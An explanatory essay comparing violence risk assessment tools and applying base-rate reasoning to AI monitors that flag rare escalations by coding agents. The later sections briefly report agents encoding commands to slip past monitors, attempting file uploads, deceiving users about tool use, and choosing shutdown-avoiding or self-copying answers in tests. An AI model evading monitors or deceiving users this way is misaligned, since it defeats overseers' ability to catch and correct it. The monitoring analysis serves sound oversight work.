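*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. The studies covered 36 tools and 10,460 patients in 12 high-income countries, and 88% of the patients were men. The reviewers pooled results for violent reoffending only from independent studies with at least 100 patients.

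| Tool | Studies | Range of AUCs | Pooled AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.57–0.74 | 0.69 (0.63–0.75) |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.54–0.69 | 0.64 (0.53–0.73) |
| Historical items of the HCR-20 alone | 3 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.72 (0.65–0.79) |

The HCR-20 and the VRAG have the same pooled AUC, but this does not prove that they are equally accurate. The intervals are consistent with a difference of several points in either direction, and the studies of each tool mostly assessed different patients. Static-99 was at a disadvantage because its developers designed it to predict sexual offences, for which its pooled AUC was 0.66.

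Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of how researchers analysed the data, including a failure to check calibration. Nineteen studies had fewer than 100 patients. The reviewers acknowledge that their bias checklist was designed for general medicine and may be too strict for research on crime. Forty-seven of the studies measured violence by new offences, usually from official records, which miss unreported violence.

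An AUC for the HCR-20 may not measure how well expert judgment predicts violence. Researchers can add up the 20 ratings to get a total between 0 and 40, as Coid and colleagues did, and then test that total as if it were an actuarial score.

An earlier review, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), covered a wider range of people. It included 24,847 participants in 73 samples, some from prisons and some from psychiatric services. The original researchers provided unpublished figures for 43 of the samples. Tools that predict violence had a median AUC of 0.72.

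The reviewers also counted everyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. The tools then flagged 92% of the people who later became violent, but also 64% of those who did not. In a typical sample, about 32% of people became violent, so the tools would flag roughly 730 of every 1,000 people. About 41% of those flagged became violent, while 91% of those rated low risk did not. The tools were therefore much better at identifying people who were unlikely to be violent than those who would be.

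Fazel and colleagues found no evidence that actuarial tools and structured judgment differed in accuracy. But only one of the four tools for predicting violence, the VRAG, was actuarial, so the comparison for violence depends on how it performed against the other three.

Few studies compare the two methods directly. Heilbrun, Fairfax-Columbo and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Assessment for Future Offending*, found five, including one meta-analysis. Three showed no significant difference, and two favoured structured judgment. One of those two compared Static-99 with a structured tool for sexual violence in 122 offenders at a Dutch hospital. But Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, in a meta-analysis that Acklin and Velasquez describe, ranked actuarial methods as the most accurate, followed by mixtures of actuarial and clinical methods, structured judgment, and unstructured judgment.

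Palo Alto University's recent research summary, *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, concludes that the two methods are about equally accurate. It cites a 2011 review of 68 studies with 25,980 participants that reached the same conclusion. It also cites a preregistered 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which found that risk assessment tools predict better than unstructured judgment. That finding supports using some kind of tool, but it does not help much in choosing between the HCR-20 and the VRAG.

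According to the same article, studies with a tool's designer among the authors reported predictive accuracy about twice as high as independent studies did, which is a reason to distrust the more impressive results. None of the 25 studies by designers disclosed the conflict of interest. Ogonah and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling only independent studies.

### Why most tools reach about the same accuracy

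Many tools may perform alike because they draw on the same few facts about a person's past. Heilbrun and colleagues describe an experiment that compared established actuarial tools with four new ones made by picking items at random from the existing tools. None of the tools was substantially more accurate than the others. This fits Dawes's finding that the exact weights in a formula matter little, and suggests that the exact choice of items may not matter much either, as long as each has some connection with violence.

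The pooled results for the HCR-20 are similar. Its ten historical items alone predicted at least as well as all 20 items together. Assessors who only want to rank patients could save time by leaving out the other ten, but they would lose information needed for a management plan.

More complex formulas have not clearly done better. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 40 models from 38 studies, using methods such as neural networks. Their AUCs ranged from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.98. Most of the highest figures come from studies that never tested the model on people from another place or period. Only three studies did so, and accuracy fell each time:

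| Model | AUC in the original data | AUC in new data |
|---|---|---|
| Violent reoffending within six months | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Violent reoffending within two years | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Violent crime | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| General violent behaviour | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The usual cause of such a fall is overfitting, in which a model learns coincidences in its training data that do not recur elsewhere. The risk is greatest when the data contain many variables and few violent people. One study had 67 variables and 26 violent outcomes, and reported an AUC of 0.91. The reviewers rated 31 of the 38 studies as having a high risk of bias and did not recommend any of the models for use. They also argue that complex methods seldom do much better than simple regression on ordinary records with a moderate number of variables.

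### The final rating against the sum of the items

Heilbrun and colleagues found five studies that tested whether assessors' final ratings add predictive information to the sum of the items. In all five, the final rating significantly improved predictions based on the sum, which suggests that assessors would lose useful information if they only added up the items. This result is more favourable to expert judgment than Grove and Meehl's conclusion that clinicians usually lose accuracy when they depart from a formula.

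The result means that the final rating contains some information that the sum lacks, not that the rating on its own predicts better than the sum. A formula could use that information too, by including the assessor's rating as one more item.

The plain sum is also easy to improve on, because it weights every item equally, including those that predict nothing in a particular group. Coid and colleagues followed 409 patients after discharge from secure units in England and Wales. Six of the ten historical items did not predict violence significantly better than chance. One of the six was a history of violence, probably because most of these patients had one. An assessor who paid less attention to such items could do better than the sum without special insight into the person.

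At least three of the five studies had an author who had helped design the tool, so the finding needs independent confirmation. Guy's broader 2008 survey of 113 studies gives some support. According to Palo Alto University, it found that structured judgment was about as accurate as actuarial tools, particularly when researchers tested the final ratings instead of the totals. Overall, the evidence suggests that the final judgment does not reduce accuracy and may improve it a little.

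### Whether assessors agree

Two trained assessors can usually reach similar scores with either tool. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if assessors agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In a pilot for the Zurich study, two psychologists scored the VRAG, and the kappas for their agreement were 0.70 to 0.89. Coid and colleagues had four assessors rate 20 cases with the HCR-20 and found an agreement coefficient of 0.92 for the total score.

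Both results come from research projects with trained assessors, and they concern only the items and totals. Two people who give the same HCR-20 ratings may still disagree about whether the overall risk is moderate or high, because the HCR-20 leaves that decision to the assessor. With the VRAG, assessors who agree on every item must reach the same total.

Examiners tend to agree less in ordinary practice than in research studies. Acklin and Velasquez describe panels in Hawaii, where three examiners independently judge whether a defendant was criminally responsible. All three agreed in only 23 of 50 cases. A separate study of such panels found a kappa of 0.39, which would mean agreement in about 70% of cases if each examiner reached each verdict half the time. These figures show how much examiners can disagree, but they don't measure the reliability of the HCR-20, because the examiners mostly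 used unstructured judgment and were not predicting violence.

Assessors who use a formula can still disagree about the facts they enter into it. In field trials of the current American diagnostic manual, clinicians' agreement on schizophrenia had a kappa of only 0.46. That diagnosis changes a VRAG total by four points, enough to move many people into a different risk band. Assessors may also score in favour of the side that hired them.

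### When the assessor does not know

Assessors often have to rate someone without all the facts, and how they record missing information can affect the result. On the HCR-20, zero means that a factor is absent, so a researcher who enters zero for missing information treats "unknown" as "no". Tennessee's VRAG form also allows a zero for missing information, but many of its items have negative points. For personality disorder, "no" is −2 and "yes" is +3, so zero falls between them. Assessors must also list the items they scored this way.

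Laake, Roaldset and colleagues (2026), in *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth*, examined whether missing information is itself a warning sign. They studied 517 young people in four psychiatric units and four residential care institutions. Staff completed a 12-item checklist called V-RISK-Y when each person arrived, and could answer "don't know" for items they lacked information on. Staff later recorded violence or threats by 59 of the young people.

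For 11 of the 12 items, violence was more common among those with a "don't know" than among those with a "no". The differences were statistically significant for three items:

| Item | Violent if staff answered "no" | Violent if staff answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Poor insight | 4.8% | 16.0% |
| Lack of empathy | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| Unrealistic planning | 7.3% | 13.8% |

Part of this gap was due to differences in who received which answer. Boys were more often violent than girls, and violence was more common in residential care than in the psychiatric units. After the researchers adjusted for sex and type of institution, only lack of empathy still showed a significant difference, with a "don't know" carrying about twice the odds of violence. If no real differences existed, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive.

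The study is therefore weak evidence that "don't know" predicts violence, but it does show that "don't know" and "no" can't safely be treated as the same answer. Either method can keep them separate. In earlier analyses of V-RISK-Y, researchers scored "no" as zero, "don't know" as one, "maybe" as two and "yes" as three. An assessor using structured judgment could instead ask why the information is missing, and treat a young person's refusal to talk differently from a file that arrived late.

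### The case for each method

Supporters of actuarial scores value their consistency, since everyone gets the same weights and an assessor's sympathy or dislike cannot change how the items combine. Scores can also be checked. If a table lists a 44% risk for a score, researchers can follow people with that score and count how many reoffend, as the Zurich study did. A rating of "high" is harder to prove wrong because it isn't tied to an expected rate of violence.

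The drawback of consistency is that the score may not reflect new facts. Heilbrun and colleagues give the example of a man with a violent history who suffers a serious head injury in a car accident. An actuarial tool made up mostly of historical items would still rate him as high risk, while an assessor using structured judgment could take the injury into account.

This resembles Meehl's broken leg, but what the assessor should conclude is less clear. The injury could leave the man physically unable to attack anyone. But Ogonah and colleagues suggest head trauma as a possible sign of increased risk, because it can change a person's emotions and behaviour. An assessor who notices the injury might therefore adjust the rating in the wrong direction.

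Supporters of structured judgment also argue that courts need an explanation of the individual case. In 2013, the Supreme Court of Virginia upheld the exclusion of part of a psychologist's evidence about Mark Lawlor, who had appealed against a death sentence. The psychologist would have said that Lawlor's age, education and record in custody pointed to a low risk of violence in prison. The court dismissed such inferences from other people's behaviour as "statistical speculation". The demand for individual evidence worked against the defendant in this case. It also relies on the formulation more than the research justifies, because a convincing explanation of one person's case does not necessarily predict their behaviour accurately.

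The strongest argument for structured judgment is that it can guide prevention. Staff cannot change a man's childhood or his age when he committed an offence, but they can treat his drinking or find him somewhere else to live. Coid and colleagues tested whether the changeable items in the HCR-20 were useful for this purpose. They compared ratings for a six-month period with violence in the next six months, and then with violence in the same period as the ratings.

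| HCR-20 ratings | AUC for violence in the next six months | AUC for violence in the same six months |
|---|---|---|
| Violent ideation or intent | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Symptoms of major mental disorder | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| All five clinical items | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The researchers argue that a changeable factor may cause violence and still be a poor long-term predictor, because it may have disappeared by the time violence could occur. In earlier research, for example, delusions of persecution did not predict violence over the following ten weeks but were strongly associated with it within the same ten weeks, apparently because they made patients angry. Staff who want to prevent violence would therefore need to reassess patients often and act quickly.

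The figures for the same period may also be higher because violence came first and caused the stress or instability. The study could not establish the order of events. Assessors used the same staff interviews and patient files to rate the factors and to identify violence, so knowing about an attack could have influenced their ratings. The factors are possible targets for treatment, but these results don't prove that changing them would reduce violence.

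A randomised trial can test more directly whether structured tools reduce violence, by comparing patients whose staff use one with patients whose staff do not. In 2015, Coid and colleagues knew of only one such trial, and it had not shown a reduction. A management plan is an advantage only if staff carry it out and its measures work.

### Why prevention can make a correct prediction look wrong

If staff identify a dangerous patient and prevent the violence, the prediction will appear in the records as a false alarm. Suppose a hospital rates 100 patients as high risk and another 100 as low risk. Without intervention, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would become violent. Staff then give every high-risk patient a management plan, which prevents violence by 30 of the 40.

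| | Without plans | With plans for high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Violent patients rated as high risk | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Violent patients rated as low risk | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The patients and their ratings are the same in both columns. The ratings helped staff reduce the number of violent patients from 50 to 20, but someone who saw only the results with plans would think the ratings were no better than guessing.

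Those results would look the same if the ratings were worthless, the plans had no effect and 10% of patients became violent regardless. Because outcomes alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, Ogonah and colleagues ask researchers to report what treatment and supervision people received after an assessment, which most studies do not do consistently. Time in hospital or prison during follow-up causes a similar problem, because it reduces people's opportunities to reoffend.

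A comparison group would provide better evidence. If the hospital gave plans to a random half of its high-risk patients, about 40% of the others would become violent, compared with 10% of those with plans. These results would show that both the ratings and the plans worked. But few hospitals would leave patients they considered dangerous without a plan, so a realistic trial would probably compare a new plan with usual care.

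When staff act on a tool's results and prevent violence, the tool can look less accurate than it is. This applies to the VRAG too, but the effect could be larger for the HCR-20, because its assessment includes a management plan. An AUC equal to the VRAG's may therefore understate how well the HCR-20 predicts, but its supporters would need evidence that the plans prevented violence. Without it, they could explain away any false alarm as a success. Prevention also can't explain cases where an assessor rates someone as low risk and that person becomes violent.

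## What happens to an accurate monitor when escalations are rare?

When escalations are rare enough, even an accurate monitor is wrong about nearly every transcript it flags. The tools for predicting violence that Fazel and colleagues reviewed were wrong about most of the people they flagged, even though about a third of people in a typical sample became violent. Serious escalations by AI agents may be thousands of times rarer than that, so false alarms can easily outnumber true cases.

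### From sensitivity to positive predictive value

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, from three numbers: the base rate *p*, the sensitivity *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Out of *N* transcripts, *pN* contain an escalation, and the monitor flags a share *s* of them, which makes *spN* true flags. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and the monitor flags a share *f* of them, which makes *f*(1 − *p*)*N* false flags. Dividing the true flags by all the flags removes *N*:

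positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Vrieze gives the same formula for psychological tests in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*. Suppose a developer has 10 million transcripts, 100 of which contain an escalation. The monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Escalation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99,999 | 100,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,906 |
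| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,054 is right. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, reading them all would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work.

The monitor still narrows the search a great deal. A flagged transcript is about 95 times as likely as a randomly chosen one to contain an escalation, and only about one in two million unflagged transcripts contains one. But because the base rate is 1 in 100,000, only about 1 in 1,000 flagged transcripts contains an escalation.

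Better sensitivity would hardly help, because catching every escalation would add only five true flags to the existing 100,000. The developer has to reduce false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could raise only 95 false alarms among the 9,999,900 harmless transcripts, or about 1 in 105,000. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it usually catches fewer true cases too. If sensitivity fell to 50%, the monitor could raise only 50 false alarms, or about 1 in 200,000, for half its flags to be correct.

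### When "no" is the more accurate answer

*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) showed that a valid test can make more mistakes than someone who always gives the more common answer. The monitor above is an extreme case. It raises 99,999 false alarms and misses five escalations, so it is wrong about 100,004 transcripts. Someone who answered "no escalation" every time would be wrong about only 100.

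The general condition follows from counting errors. Always answering "no" is wrong in a share *p* of cases. The monitor is wrong in a share (1 − *s*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*), its misses plus its false alarms. The monitor makes fewer errors only if

*f*(1 − *p*) < *sp*

which means that it must raise fewer false flags than true ones. In other words, its positive predictive value must be above one half. For the monitor in the example, that again requires a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 105,000.

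According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues tended to mistake a sign's sensitivity for its predictive accuracy. Someone who made this mistake with a monitor that catches 95% of escalations would conclude that a flagged transcript is 95% likely to contain one, when the correct figure is about 0.1%.

Counting errors treats a missed escalation and a false alarm as equally bad, which few developers would accept. Compared with always answering "no", the monitor catches 95 escalations but causes 99,999 unnecessary reviews, so it is worth running if missing an escalation is more than about 1,053 times as bad as reading a harmless transcript. That could easily be true if the escalation is a serious breach and the review takes five minutes, but it is much less likely if every flag shuts down somebody's work. Meehl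 and Rosen's result is a strong reason not to treat a flag as proof of an escalation, but a developer may still have good reason to review the flagged transcript.

### Adding a second reviewer

Developers can cut false alarms by having a second reviewer read only what the first monitor flagged. Suppose this reviewer has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. On average, it keeps 85.5 of the 95 true flags and about 1,000 of the 99,999 false ones. A third such reviewer would reduce both by the same proportions again.

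| | True cases left | Harmless cases left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first monitor | 95 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| After the second reviewer | 85.5 | 1,000 | 7.9% |
| After a third reviewer | 77 | 10 | 88% |

Two stages cut the reading from four years to about 90 hours, and after a third stage most flags are correct. Each stage also discards some real escalations, and by the end the developer has missed 23 of the 100 that occurred.

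These figures depend heavily on independence, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a harmless transcript when the first monitor has misjudged it. In practice, the same transcripts may mislead both. Suppose an agent deletes a directory because its user asked for this in an email that isn't in the transcript. Any reviewer who sees only the transcript will see an unexplained deletion. Two LLM judges may also share a bias from training on similar text. Psychologists have the same difficulty when they combine imperfect tests. *Application of Bayes' Theorem in Valuating Depression Tests Performance* notes that the results are generally correlated even among people with the same true condition.

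The next table shows what happens if the second reviewer repeats more of the first monitor's mistakes. The reviewer's false-alarm rate over all harmless transcripts could still be 1% in every row, because it might raise fewer false alarms on the transcripts the first monitor did not flag.

| Share of first monitor's false alarms repeated | False flags left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
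| 1% (independent errors) | 1,000 | 7.9% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 90,000 | 0.09% |

In the last row, the reviewer keeps 90% of the true flags and 90% of the false ones, so the remaining flags are no more reliable than before. The developer has added a second review and lost about ten real escalations.

A developer should therefore test the second reviewer on harmless transcripts that the first monitor has flagged, because its error rate on ordinary transcripts could be very misleading. Giving the reviewer other evidence, such as system logs or a chance to ask the user, should also make it less likely to repeat the first monitor's mistakes. OpenAI has several monitors, some based on older models, read its internal coding sessions. This helps to the extent that the older models make different mistakes.

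### Citation checkers at realistic base rates

Researchers have measured this loss of precision in tools that look for citations invented by language models. These tools check reference lists rather than agents, but what they look for is also rare. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Conferences have begun to screen submissions automatically, and a false alarm there means that a named author is wrongly accused.

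In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a benchmark of 2,526 references, some real and some with errors such as invented titles or swapped authors. In the part they used for their main results, 54% of the references had errors, but they take about 2% as a realistic rate for a conference. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are their measurements, and the last two follow from Bayes' rule.

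| Checker | Bad citations caught | False-alarm rate | Flags right if 54% are bad | Flags right if 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% |

When the four checkers flag a citation on the benchmark, each is right more than half the time, but none would be at a base rate of 2%. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 catch the same share of bad citations, but at that rate a reviewer would have to read about nine of Claude's flags to find one bad citation, and about 39 of DeepSeek's. Gemini's flags are the most reliable of the four, but it misses more than half of the bad citations, so positive predictive value alone is not enough to choose a checker.

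A base rate of 2% is also high for this purpose. If the base rate were 1 in 100,000, only about one in 17,000 of Claude's flags would be right. A probability learned on the benchmark would also be too high and need correcting for the lower base rate.

When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search three bibliographic databases, it caught 97% of bad citations instead of 84%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. If any one of several imperfect sources can trigger a flag, their false alarms add up. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference when all the sources lack it or when one contradicts it, and sending other doubtful cases to a human.

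Kim and colleagues also tested a two-stage system, in which a rule-based program called bibtex-updater settled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99% of bad citations with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. If 2% of citations were bad, about 35% of its flags would be correct. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

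The false-alarm rate was unstable. GPT-5.1's rose from 41% to 76% on a separate set containing papers published after its training data ended, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as fake. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. A developer who needs a rate near 1 in 105,000 would have to keep it there across new tasks, tools and versions of the monitor.

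### Estimating the base rate from a clean record

The example assumed 100 escalations, but real developers do not know the true number. In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. The misbehaviour OpenAI found included encoding commands to get around monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet.

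The moderate alerts occur in at most about 1 in 10,000 sessions. Even if all of them were mistakes, the false-alarm rate at that level would be at most about 0.01%, compared with 1% in the earlier example. With a 0.01% rate and the same 95% sensitivity, about 9% of flags in the example would be right after a single stage. However, a monitor can also raise few alerts because it misses a lot, so a low number of alerts isn't enough to show that it is good.

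The absence of top-level alerts puts a limit on how common serious escalations could be. If each session independently has a chance *p* of a serious escalation, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If we cautiously take "tens of millions" to mean 10 million, the bound is three serious escalations per 10 million sessions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the same number of sessions would have contained about 100 serious escalations. The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be zero.

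This calculation assumes the monitor reads every session and catches every escalation. If it reads a share *c* of sessions and catches a share *s* of the escalations in them, the chance that a session produces a true alert is *csp*, so the bound becomes 3/(*ncs*).

| Sessions monitored | Sensitivity | Upper bound per 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 3.2 |
| 99.9% | 50% | 6 |
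| 99.9% | 10% | 30 |
| 50% | 50% | 12 |

OpenAI reports 99.9% coverage, so the main uncertainty is sensitivity. Its monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, which is encouraging, but employees are most likely to notice obvious misbehaviour. If a model could always hide some kind of escalation from the monitor, sensitivity for that kind would be zero, and the clean record would put no upper limit on how often it happens. Developers can look for missed cases by having people read a sample of unflagged transcripts.

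The correction for coverage also assumes that escalations are equally common in monitored and unmonitored sessions. The sessions outside OpenAI's monitoring were mostly in bespoke or local setups and may well differ from the rest. If 0.1% of 10 million sessions were unmonitored, that would be 10,000 sessions. If one in 100 of those went seriously wrong, monitoring would miss 100 escalations. A serious incident in July 2026 occurred where monitoring was not running.

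Sessions are also not fully independent, as Anthropic's four linked incidents showed. A developer learns much less from a thousand clean sessions of one routine task than from a thousand clean sessions of varied tasks. Switching to a new model weakens the evidence, because the old sessions show how its predecessor behaved.

The rule of three also applies to false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 105,000, a developer would need to test it on about 315,000 transcripts known to be harmless and get no false flags.

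### Extrapolating from small tests

A test of 900 prompts with no failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 300. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from such a test by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that seems safe after one try may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

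Most of the danger often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse prompts than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse in four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *q* of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log *q*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
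4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a large deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line implies that −log *q* for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log *q* has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern holds, it will be about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

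Many small risks can also add up, even when no single prompt is likely to cause a failure. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues first tested their method, which forecasts from the highest scores, on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for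 Jones and colleagues' method.

Another experiment, closer to the problem of escalation, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They forecast how many system prompts would lead the model to choose the bad answer, using only tests in which none had. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

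An estimate within a factor of 11 is good for an event nobody has yet seen, but it leaves the positive predictive value very uncertain. If the true base rate in the earlier example could be 11 times lower or higher than 1 in 100,000, the share of flags that are correct after the second reviewer could be anywhere from 0.8% to 48%.

The forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while real deployments may be millions of times larger. The method fits a line to ten data points, so a few unusual prompts can change the slope. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, but real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what an agent does with real tools.

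### Rates from simulated deployment

OpenAI tries to avoid unrealistic test prompts by replaying real conversations with a new model before its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last response and had the new model write another. Automated graders then checked the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. The share of responses with each kind was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model was released, the same graders measured the real rate.

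OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 messages would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

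The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. On average, these forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Simulation did better than this baseline for 11 of the 20 categories. It was more useful when behaviour changed, coming closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

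Much of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, the simulated rates still differed from the real ones. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For a typical category, the real rates also varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models.

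Simulated conversations have a clear advantage over traditional evaluations, which models can recognise and may treat differently. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks, and developers don't want an unreleased model to repeat those actions on live systems. OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 internal coding sessions. It gave this model the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. When a separate model compared pairs of real and simulated sessions, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.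 Without the extra material, the rate was 11.6%.

The graders raise false alarms too, and for a rare behaviour these can outnumber the correct detections. Suppose the behaviour occurs in one message per 100,000, and a grader catches 95% of cases but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless messages. The grader will flag about 11 messages per 100,000, and ten of them will be harmless. Because the forecast and the measured rate both rely on this grader, they could agree closely and still be about 11 times too high. A developer can subtract the expected false alarms only if it knows the grader's false-alarm rate very precisely.

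Sample size sets another limit. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real messages for new kinds of misbehaviour. If the audit noticed every case, the rule of three would give a bound of about 1 in 233,000. They more cautiously assumed that it would notice a new kind only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, so they could rule out only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

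Serious escalations may well be rarer than that. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. But however many old conversations a developer replays, they may never give a new model the chance to misuse any abilities its predecessor lacked.

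## Can a stated probability of escalation be trusted?

Trusting a monitor's stated probability of escalation requires comparing its earlier probabilities with what happened in similar traffic. A high AUC can't replace that comparison, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

The revised Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG-R) can rank people well and still give badly wrong probabilities. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* (Wirove, Olver and Haag, 2022) studied people in Alberta whom courts had found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder, including 405 with five-year records. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.71, which is typical of such tools. But the published norms implied about 101 violent reoffenders, and courts convicted only 22 people of a new violent offence.

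| VRAG-R band | People | Expected to reoffend | Did reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 87 | 8% | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 64 | 9% | 2 (3%) |
| 3 | 53 | 18% | 3 (6%) |
| 4 | 48 | 19% | 3 (6%) |
| 5 | 32 | 25% | 2 (6%) |
| 6 | 43 | 37% | 1 (2%) |
| 7 | 21 | 45% | 2 (10%) |
| 8 | 30 | 58% | 3 (10%) |
| 9 (highest) | 27 | 80% | 5 (19%) |

A calibration plot graphs the same comparison. Each band is a point, with the expected rate on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. If the probabilities are right, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the tool overstates the risk, and in Alberta all nine were below it. An overconfident forecaster's points fall below the diagonal at high probabilities and above it at low ones, because the stated probabilities are too extreme in both directions.

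Wrong probabilities matter most when a decision depends on a threshold. If a review board had detained everyone with a stated risk above 50%, it would have held the 57 people in the top two bands, only eight of whom reoffended violently. A board that wanted only to supervise the riskiest 57 people most closely could have used the same scores without harm.

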